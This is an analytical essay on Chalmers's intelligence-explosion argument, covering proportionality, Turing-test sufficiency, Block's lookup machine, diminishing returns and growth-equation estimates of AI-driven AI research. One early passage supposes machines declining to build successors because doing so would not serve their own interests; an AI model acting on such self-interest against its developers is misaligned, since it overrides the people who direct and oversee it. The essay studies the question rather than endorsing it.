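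Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something, is motivated enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Every defeater is therefore either a lack of motivation or an unfavourable circumstance, such as an energy shortage.

Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then mean little more than that a singularity will happen unless it doesn't. If a machine could build a better one but refuses, that is a defeater and the argument stands, but if it is unable to, the amplification premise is false. Chalmers admits that resource limits make this distinction less clear. A company that can't afford the computers for its next model might count as unable to build it or merely as prevented from doing so.

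Shortages stop most feedback loops in nature, but Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. He thinks lack of motivation is the most likely defeater. People might decide against building such machines, or governments might use laws or force to stop them. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that a more capable successor would not be in their interests.

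Chalmers accepts that a single machine strongly motivated to build better machines could overcome these obstacles if it is the first above-human AI. If others exist before it, they might be able to stop it.

When Chalmers discussed deliberate prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't try it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. Others now discuss such restrictions as policy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists monthly speed limits on improvement, compulsory pauses and bans on some methods. A ban that everyone obeyed would be a defeater for the whole conclusion, whereas a speed limit might only make the "soon after" claim false.

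### The induction

Chalmers calls the first above-human machine AI₁ and its creator, which may be human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is *δ* (delta). One system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least *δ*. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ is related to AI₂ in the same way, and so on. The induction has three premises.

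1. If there is above-human AI, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever one machine in the sequence exists, there will be a next one, absent defeaters.
3. If the sequence continues without end, there will be superintelligence.

The first is true by definition. The third is true if enough steps of size *δ* add up to superintelligence, as they do when Chalmers counts steps as ratios. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second.

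Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can build scores 110. This machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its creators. If it is also 10 percent better at designing machines, the best machine it can build scores 121, which is 10 percent more than the best machine people could build. By the same reasoning, that machine can build one that scores 133.1, and so on.

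The proportionality thesis is the assumption that, in Chalmers's words, increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Without this assumption, the machine that scores 110 might be unable to build one that scores higher.

Proportionality alone doesn't guarantee that each machine will be better than its designer. Suppose people score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 90. If design ability is proportional to intelligence, that machine can build nothing better than 81, the next nothing better than 72.9, and each generation is worse than the last. The sequence grows only if the first designer can build something better than itself. The premise of strong AI meets this condition, because strong AI would show that people can build something that surpasses them. The proportionality thesis then implies that their machines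 can do the same.

McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that *δ* is fixed, so his definitions rule out ever smaller steps. This is correct, but the definitions don't guarantee that another step of the required size is possible. If the first machine is 10 percent better than its creator, the second 5 percent better than the first, the third 2.5 percent better than the second, and so on, no machine gets more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. On Chalmers's definitions, the second machine isn't an AI₂, because its 5 percent lead is too small, so the sequence stops at AI₁.

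### The case for proportionality

Chalmers offers rather little evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the increase in the next generation well over 10 percent. He gives Turing as an example, suggesting that Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

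Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes two objections to this example. First, the example comes from one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that large returns would last through many generations. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems.

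Both objections seem right. Turing's computers also designed nothing, so the example covers one step of a process that is supposed to repeat. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who makes a similar complaint about the whole argument. He thinks it confuses being intelligent enough to do a task with being able to improve that intelligence.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of machine, one size of step, and a limited number of generations, such as 100. This restricted claim is much easier to believe than the claim that design ability always keeps pace with intelligence, but establishing it still takes far more than one historical example. Chalmers thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published responses to his article concentrated on it.

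A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley showed how much the argument depends on proportionality by applying Good's reasoning to her own profession. In her version, which Chalmers calls an analogy or perhaps a parody, a superteacher is someone whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

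Hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, in which teachers train ever better teachers, although the argument for one has the same form as Good's. Chalmers doubts that people know how to train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who teach 10 percent better, particularly near the limits of the human brain. A defender of Good can reply that AI designers can change the machine itself, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils have. That reply may well be correct, but it is a claim about how AI works and does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

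### Forty-nine generations

If proportionality holds, the number of generations it takes to reach Chalmers's threshold of 100 times human intelligence depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If each is 10 percent more capable than the one before, the *n*th machine has 1.1ⁿ times the ability of the people who built the first. The 48th machine has about 97 times their ability and the 49th about 107 times, so it takes 49 generations to pass the threshold.

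The next table gives the result for other steps. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can now take three months or more, so the third column allows three months for each generation. The last column allows two years.

| Gain per generation | Generations to pass 100 times | At three months each | At two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 116 years | 926 years |
| 5% | 95 | 24 years | 190 years |
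| 10% | 49 | 12 years | 98 years |
| 50% | 12 | 3 years | 24 years |
| 100% | 7 | 21 months | 14 years |

The induction puts no limit on how long each step takes, so it doesn't establish "soon after". If "soon after" means within 30 years, 49 generations have a little over seven months each. Chalmers separately assumes that above-human machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain, which would make each step quicker than the one from humans to the first machine.

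Faster thinking shortens only part of the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He points out that this time varies enormously with what is being improved. Better software around an existing model can take seconds, a better way to train models takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He doubts that the quickest loops would get far by themselves, because they improve only a small part of the system. He also thinks each loop probably has some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can remove.

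Proportionality also requires relative growth, meaning that each step is a percentage increase rather than a fixed amount. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it counts as the same increase as going from 2 to 3. A sequence that starts at 100 and gains 10 points each generation takes 990 generations to reach 10,000, and each gain is a smaller share of the total than the last.

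### Ten percent of what?

These calculations assume a scale on which "10 percent more able" has a meaning. Chess has such a scale. In a standard model that Ord describes, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that the first beats the second. Ignoring draws, a program 10 percent stronger than its predecessor wins about 52 percent of their games. After 49 such improvements, the latest program beats the original in about 99 percent of games.

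Chess players' Elo ratings are essentially the logarithm of this strength, so on the Elo scale the same programs improve by equal amounts instead of equal percentages. Ord concludes that one can describe the same progress in chess as exponential or linear, and that it is unclear which description is better.

Intelligence has no agreed scale like this. On the invented scale from earlier, the most intelligent human scores 1,000, or 3 on its logarithmic version. Forty-nine gains of 10 percent multiply the original score by more than 100, but they raise the logarithmic score only from 3 to about 5. The last machine is therefore a superintelligence on the original scale but less than twice as intelligent as the human on the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic scale, each generation's percentage gain is also smaller than the one before, so the proportionality thesis fails for the same machines.

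One way to avoid this problem is to measure something that has its own unit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about two to four years.

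A hundred times the time horizon is clearly not a hundred times human intelligence, though, which is the ratio the argument needs. It might mean going from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take two and a half working weeks. Ord argues that even a system with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, and might still lack abilities such as creativity.

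On at least one formal measure of intelligence, a machine would be less intelligent than the machine that designed it, which is the opposite of what the induction assumes. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised machines by the computable ordinals they know. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The paper suggests that a machine that designs another would know the creation's code and know that the creation's mathematical statements are true. The designer could use this knowledge to go beyond anything the creation knows, so the creation would be less intelligent. The chain of designers would then have to end, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends.

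This result is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that designers can vouch for the truth of everything their creation asserts, which engineers who train a neural network can't do. The paper also describes a possible way around the result, in which two machines each write part of a third and keep their own part secret. Still, the result shows that nobody can prove amplification without choosing a measure of intelligence.

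### How much depends on the premise?

The physicist Michael Nielsen offers a way to put numbers on the argument in his blog post *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), which divides Vinge's scenario into three events.

- A: within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far more intelligent than people.
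- C: this transforms the world beyond recognition.

If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, the probability of all this is

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where p(B|A) is the probability of B given that A happens. Nielsen doesn't try to say what the right probabilities are. He gives the ranges that he thinks a reasonable person could hold, along with narrower ones for a person of moderate views. The last row of the table shows what happens if that person becomes certain of A.

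| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 90% | 20 to 80% |
| B, given A | 10 to 90% | 20 to 80% |
| C, given B | 20 to 90% | 30 to 80% |
| C | 0.2 to 73% | 1 to 51% |
| C, if A is certain | 2 to 81% | 6 to 64% |

Granting human-level AI raises the extreme sceptic's estimate from 0.2 to 2 percent and the enthusiast's from 73 to 81 percent. The gap between them widens slightly in percentage points, although the ratio of their estimates falls from about 365 to about 40. Most of the disagreement remains because it is about something other than whether people could build human-level AI.

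Nielsen uses "Singularity" for C, the transformation of the world, but here it means B. If A is certain, the probability of B is between 10 and 90 percent in Nielsen's widest range. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers are still divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

Thorstad's position falls outside even the widest range. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. Nielsen would probably call this overconfident. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time, and argues that nobody understands intelligence well enough to put B much below 10 percent. Thorstad, by contrast, regards sustained explosive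 growth as an extraordinary claim that deserves a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it.

Nielsen's rule is hard to use against Thorstad because the result depends on how many steps one counts. B combines extension with amplification, and if each of these gets its own range of 10 to 90 percent, the range for B given A becomes 1 to 81 percent. The sceptic's lowest reasonable estimate falls by a factor of ten without any new evidence about machines. Nielsen's figures work better as a description of where people disagree than as limits on what they may believe.

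No one can set A to 100 percent just because a machine has passed the Turing test, since A requires a computer of at least human intelligence. Strong AI would satisfy A and also complete the extension step. Suppose someone gives extension a 50 percent chance once there is human-level AI, and amplification a 60 percent chance after that. Her probability for a singularity is 30 percent if she is certain of human-level AI, and 60 percent if she is certain of strong AI.

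## Which abilities must exceed the human level

Some people think a machine that passed the Turing test would be enough to start a singularity. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the computer scientist Kevin Korb dismissed reports that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the test, but wrote that passing a genuine Turing test would be "sufficient to launch the Technological Singularity". Kurzweil disagrees. He expects a machine to pass the test in 2029 and the singularity to follow only in the mid-2040s.

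### Shoppers and engineers

Korb takes the Turing test to imply that a machine that can pass as human must be at least as intelligent as a normal human. He then appeals to Good to argue that people could set such a machine to improving itself, and that the improvements would come faster and faster.

Good was writing about a machine that far surpasses every human, including every designer of machines. A machine only as intelligent as a normal human might know no more about improving itself than most people know about improving a brain. A hundred people from a shopping mall could not improve a mind, Kurzweil argues, while a hundred scientists and engineers might, and a machine that passes the Turing test is closer to the shoppers.

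Korb's own view of software makes his claim harder to accept. He thought 500 years was a far more reasonable estimate than fifteen for building a software model of the human brain, partly because people have been so slow to improve at designing and testing programs. If professional programmers need centuries to do that, adding another mind of normal ability would hardly shorten the work.

Korb could answer that normal people can learn. Some of the shoppers would be good engineers after ten years of training, and once one machine had learned engineering, its owners could copy it as often as they liked. Passing the test would then start a process that leads to a singularity, and Kurzweil's fifteen years would leave time for the training. This seems the best defence of Korb's claim, but it relies on an ability that the test barely measures. A judge might teach the machine a card game and see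 how well it plays, but that would be weak evidence that it could learn to design processors.

The evidence a pass provides also depends on why the machine was built. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that is built to track rats across a city and, to its builder's astonishment, passes the Turing test. This would be strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody designed the machine to converse. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be built for that purpose.

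The models that passed the Turing test in San Diego don't quite fit this prediction. They were general-purpose language models, so their scores are better evidence of wider ability than a purpose-built chatbot's would be. But their makers had trained them on vast amounts of human writing, and the experimenters told them what sort of person to play, so their good imitation of a person is much less surprising than a rat tracker's would be.

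### A machine that only looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) details Block's lookup machine, which can hold a conversation and do nothing else.

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many words in that time.
2. They keep the conversations in which everything the second person types is sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
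3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is over.

The programmers could do the same for a test of any fixed length. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence of his own ability.

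Suppose an engineer asks this machine how to improve a computer chip. Imitating Aunt Bertha, it would presumably say that it has no idea. If the programmers had imitated a chip designer instead, the machine would give expert answers, but the programmers would have written them all beforehand. If the engineer tried a suggestion and reported the result, the machine could respond sensibly only because the programmers had prepared a reply to every result she might report. The singularity argument needs a machine that can design something better than its creators could, and this one can offer only designs that its creators already had.

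McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody has to write the replies, because engineers could automatically convert an intelligent program into a table of everything it would say. He argues that anyone who credits the program with a mind should credit the table with one too. Even if he is right, the table doesn't help with machine design, because the original program produced any new design the table contains, and looking that design up doesn't produce another.

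McDermott also shows that the trick works only if the test has a fixed time limit and the judges don't compare notes. If they did, they might notice that the same table produced all their conversations. The table must also include pauses, since Aunt Bertha would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

To show how large the table would be, Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

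The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the longest test a machine could pass using only a store of memorized conversations. He estimates that people speak about 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations lasting *t* seconds is then about 2^(16.7*t*), so every extra second multiplies the size of the store by about 100,000.

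Shieber first assumes, very generously, that the store holds one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus. A store the size of the universe could then cover about 37 seconds of conversation, but signals would take billions of years to cross it. If signals have to arrive in time for the machine to reply, the limit is about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile could cover less than six seconds.

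Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, but the singularity argument is about machines people could build, so Shieber's result matters more here. Such a machine can't talk to strangers for five minutes by reading from a complete table, so it has to work out at least some of its replies.

But working out replies to small talk is a different ability from designing a processor. Block's machine shows that one doesn't logically imply the other, regardless of the machine's size. The two abilities also differ in practice, since most of the shoppers can talk for an hour about almost anything but few could design any part of a computer.

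Block concludes from his example that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes this and argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. An engineer doesn't have to take a side to find out whether a machine can improve on its makers' work. She can ask it for a design they don't have and try it out.

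### Programming, science and wisdom

Chalmers restates his argument without a general measure of intelligence. He uses two particular capacities, which he calls *G* and *H*, and makes three assumptions.

1. *G* is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have *G*.
2. People can create systems with more *G* than they have themselves.
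3. *G* correlates with *H*, a capacity that people care about, so that a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in *H*.

It follows that, absent defeaters, *G* will explode and *H* will explode with it. In Chalmers's original argument, intelligence is both *G* and *H*.

To make the first two assumptions exact, let *G*(*x*) be the amount of *G* that a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) the highest amount in any system that *x* can create. Then *G*′(people) must be greater than *G*(people). Also, if one machine in the sequence, *a*, has more *G* than another, *b*, then

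*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

Chalmers's example of *G* is programming ability. Suppose people can build a machine that is 20 percent better at programming than they are. The gains then compound as they did for intelligence, and the 26th machine is more than 100 times as good as people.

Let *H* be scientific reasoning. It plausibly improves with programming ability to some extent, since a better programmer can write better simulations and better software for finding patterns in data. It doesn't have to improve as quickly as programming. If a thousandfold increase in programming ability brought only a hundredfold increase in scientific reasoning, it would take 38 generations instead of 26 to make machines a hundred times better at science. But if scientific reasoning levelled off at twice the human level, programming ability could keep growing explosively while the machines remained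 only moderately useful to scientists.

The third assumption is more doubtful if *H* is wisdom. Chalmers suggests that intelligence may correlate less well with wisdom than with the ability to calculate. Programmers can run their programs and see what goes wrong. Someone who advises a family on whether to move their father into a nursing home may never find out whether the advice was good, and the family may disagree about what would have made it good. A machine that gets better at programming would not obviously get better at giving such advice.

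Chalmers has two replies to such worries. First, the correlation needs to hold only within one type of system, not across every machine that people could build. Second, *G* doesn't have to bring *H* directly, as long as it brings the ability to create other systems that have *H*. For example, he doubts that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they could create happier systems.

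By the same reasoning, a machine that was a brilliant programmer but not at all wise might build a wise adviser. But it would need a way to tell wise advice from advice that only sounds wise, and people have no reliable method to give it. Chalmers leaves open how strong these correlations are, though he suspects that enough capacities would improve to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

Programming alone may also be too narrow to be *G*. A superb programmer who always chose the wrong experiments would never build a better AI system. Chalmers allows for this by letting two capacities amplify each other, so that a high level of both leads to significantly higher levels of each. For AI design, the self-amplifying capacity is probably a combination of several abilities, including programming and choosing experiments.

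### What it takes to design a better machine

To design its successor, a machine has to decide what to change, make the change, keep the work going for weeks or months and find out whether the change helped.

Making the change requires research and engineering skill at least about equal to that of the experts who built the machine. A less skilled machine might save the experts some time but couldn't replace them. A judge can test much of this skill in conversation by running a program that the machine writes or checking its proof. The usual Turing test doesn't test it, because a machine does better by hiding such skill. Feigenbaum's version, which uses expert players, would come much closer to testing it.

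Deciding what to change takes judgement about which problems to pursue. Suppose a laboratory has 100 promising ideas, ten of which would work, and can test ten a year. A researcher who chooses at random will find an average of one working idea a year, while one whose choices are right half the time will find five, making five times as much progress without being any better at engineering.

If a judge asks a machine which idea it would choose and why, the machine can give a persuasive reason and still be wrong. The judge could instead describe ten unpublished projects whose results the judge already knows, and ask the machine which of them succeeded. This would test whether the machine can choose well from somebody else's list, but not whether it can think of a problem worth adding to it.

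Long projects also require much greater reliability than short conversations. Suppose a machine has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and any such mistake ruins the work. It will complete eight steps, the median number of messages in the five-minute San Diego games, in about 92 percent of attempts (0.99⁸). It will complete 1,000 steps in about one attempt in 23,000. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will complete the 1,000 steps in about 37 percent of attempts. Checking its own work may therefore matter as much in long projects as doing the work.

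A conversation can measure reliability on long tasks only if it includes a task as long as the real ones, which is why METR's time horizon is based on task length.

The remaining ability, running experiments and learning from the results, is the hardest to test by conversation. A judge could type in invented results and see what the machine concludes, but this wouldn't test whether it can set up the experiment, notice faulty equipment and use what it learned in the next attempt. Korb accepts a similar criticism from Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who point out that anything like human intelligence must be able to engage with the real world, which the Turing test doesn't check. For research on AI software, the relevant part of the world is mostly computers, so a machine could do many of the experiments without a body, but making a new kind of chip would require a factory.

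A machine that was a much better engineer than the human experts, and their equal in everything else, would design AI better than they do. But its other abilities would soon limit its progress. In the laboratory example, even a perfect engineer whose choices were right half the time would get only five successes from ten tests. To do better, she would have to choose better or find a way to run more tests. Over many generations, then, the machines must either improve in all these abilities or find ways to do without the ones that don't improve.

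### Brooks's planner and carer

The idea that conversation is not enough is centuries older than the Turing test. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) recounts that René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a machine from a human. The first was language, because he thought no machine could reply appropriately to everything said to it. The second was action, where he expected that a machine might match or outdo people at some things but would fail at others, because reason can be applied to any situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think that large language models appear to do what Descartes considered inconceivable in language, but his second test is still much harder.

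In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposes replacing the Turing test with two jobs. The first is caring for an old man in his home for ten or twenty years. The robot has to lift him safely, understand him as his speech deteriorates and adjust to a grandchild who grows from a baby into a graduate. If it finds he has wet the bed and he asks it not to tell his children, it has to decide whether to keep his secret and be able to explain why.

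The second job is planning a dialysis ward for a hospital. Brooks stipulates that no one has designed a dialysis ward before, so the planner can't learn from thousands of examples. The clients don't mention most of what matters, so the planner has to realise for itself that people in the waiting room will be bored, that some patients will arrive late through no fault of their own and that cleaners need a way in. It also has to defend important features when the clients want to cut costs, and answer detailed questions from an insurance company.

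The planner's job is a lot like designing a new kind of machine. Both involve expert work on something new, a choice of which problems to solve, and a long project in which one oversight can do great damage. The carer's job is much less relevant to starting an intelligence explosion, because designing a better machine doesn't require the ability to help someone out of bed. Care work is a better example of *H*, something people would want an explosion to improve.

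Brooks asks only that the machines do as well as a person could. One reader objected that even this asks too much of the planner, since people usually do new things badly at first and improve later. In this reader's view, a system that got the ward right at its first attempt would already count as a superintelligence. In machine design, too, a good first attempt may matter less than the machine's ability to find out what is wrong with it.

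Brooks says that people would have to keep challenging the machines and evaluate them over many years, and he offers no score for either job. He compares the jobs to a doctorate, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice test. If the ability to design better machines is just as slow to assess, this is a problem for the machines as well as their human judges, because each generation must test whether its successor is a better designer before relying on it to build the next.

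## Whether the premise is enough, and whether it is needed

Suppose a company builds a machine that is better than any human at every part of designing AI, and has it design its successor. A singularity might still not follow, because the gains could shrink from one generation to the next, or the machines could spend most of their time waiting for chips and experiments. A singularity might also start without such a machine, if there were a great many ordinary minds or they ran very fast.

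### Gains that shrink

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious reason to doubt that intelligence can amplify itself. The table shows his example of a 10 percent gain that halves in each generation, with human intelligence set at 100.

| Generation | Gain | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 |
| 2 | 5% | 115.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 118.4 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 119.9 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 120.6 |
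| 10 | 0.02% | 121.3 |
| Limit | | 121.4 |

Every machine is better than its designer, but none exceeds about 1.21 times the human level. Toby Walsh gives a similar example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where each change is half the size of the last and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. His figure fits a first change that adds half the starting level, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

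The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains can still add up to any total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit even though its terms shrink towards zero. This is true, but it supports his argument less than he suggests. If successive generations of machines improved on the last by 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, they would need about 620 generations to double the human level and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to reach 100 times that level. At one generation a second, the latter would take two trillion years.

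Yampolskiy also suggests that better machines might make more valuable discoveries, so the gains might not shrink. That depends on how hard improvements are to find and how much better the machines get at looking for them.

### The growth equation

Economists who study research have an equation that separates these two things:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × L^λ.

- *A* is the level of technology. Here it means how much capability engineers can get from a given amount of computing power.
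- *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
- *φ* (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. If it is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, the easy discoveries have gone and the rest come more slowly. At exactly 1, a team of fixed size produces the same percentage growth every year.
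- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from this equation, with 1 − *β* in place of *φ*.

While people do the research, *L* depends on how many of them companies hire. Once machines do it, *L* can grow with *A*. For example, if better software halves the computing power that a machine researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. If *L* is proportional to *A*, the two powers add up, and the equation becomes

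dA/dt = k × A^(φ+λ),

where *k* is another constant. The next table starts with *A* at 1 and rising at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| *φ* + *λ* | *A* after 10 years | After 15 years | After 19 years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 180 years |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 46 years |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | 18 years |

When the sum is 1, growth stays at 10 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. When it is 0.5, growth has slowed to 5 percent a year by the time *A* reaches 4. When it is 1.5, growth has risen to 20 percent a year by that point, and *A* becomes infinite after 20 years. With any sum above 1, *A* becomes infinite in a finite time.

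No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The curve had matched decades of growth, but growth then slowed. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Still, growth has sometimes sped up and stayed fast. Hutter cites Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution.

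*A* doesn't level off in any of the table's three rows, so a ceiling like the one at 121.4 would be a separate obstacle. Chalmers's argument doesn't require acceleration either, because it assumes a constant percentage gain in each generation. Thorstad counts only accelerating growth as a singularity, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. If *φ* + *λ* turned out to be 0.5, machines might still eventually reach superintelligence, but both of these stronger claims would fail, and Chalmers's "soon after" probably would too.

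### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is working on it.

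His main example from computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the doublings continued only because companies put far more people and money into the work.

This example supports an explosion more than it might seem. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold. If machines had been doing the research, and their number had grown in proportion to the transistors, effort would also have risen three million-fold, far more than the eighteen-fold rise that the doublings required. In the equation, if *λ* is 1, these figures put *φ* at about 0.8. A fixed team would make slower and slower percentage progress, as Thorstad says, but *φ* + *λ*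 would be about 1.8.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, because more contributors can work in parallel and share their methods and results. Drug research doesn't add to its own workforce in this way, since new drugs don't do research. Applying the argument to chips assumes that research effort would grow as fast as the number of transistors. That assumption is the weak point, because extra transistors can run extra machine researchers but can't build a chip factory.

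Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

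The chess and Go results are weak evidence for this, because a steady rise on the logarithmic Elo scale means a player's odds of winning grow exponentially. But the objection also draws on weather forecasting, where changing the scale doesn't answer it, because people care about how many days ahead a forecast is useful. Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, which came out after his article first appeared, is at least a candidate.

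AI research also provides some evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each one-percent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a version that people had already improved many times, and the models made training only slightly faster.

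Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches may quickly finish its share and then be of little use. The small gains in the speedrun fit this picture, but they don't show whether the agents were poor researchers or whether few good ideas were left. A strong AI would, by assumption, reach higher than people can, so these gains are better evidence about current systems than about the machine the premise describes.

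### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI systems already improve AI research enough for progress in AI software to keep accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. They multiplied three quantities, and a product of more than 1 means that they do.

1. *The return to research.* This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the growth equation it equals *λ*/(1 − *φ*), provided that *φ* is below 1, so a return above 1 means the same as *φ* + *λ* above 1. They estimate that both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
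2. *The effect of software efficiency on capability.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Their estimate for this quantity is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. *The effect of capability on research effort.* This is how much more research gets done when the AI systems that help with it gain one point.

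The third is the hardest to measure, so they worked out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or percentage growth will slow. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer version made its research 15 percent more productive.

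To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with a model from early 2025 that scores 16 points lower. It was unclear then whether AI sped up engineering at all, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, well below 15. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

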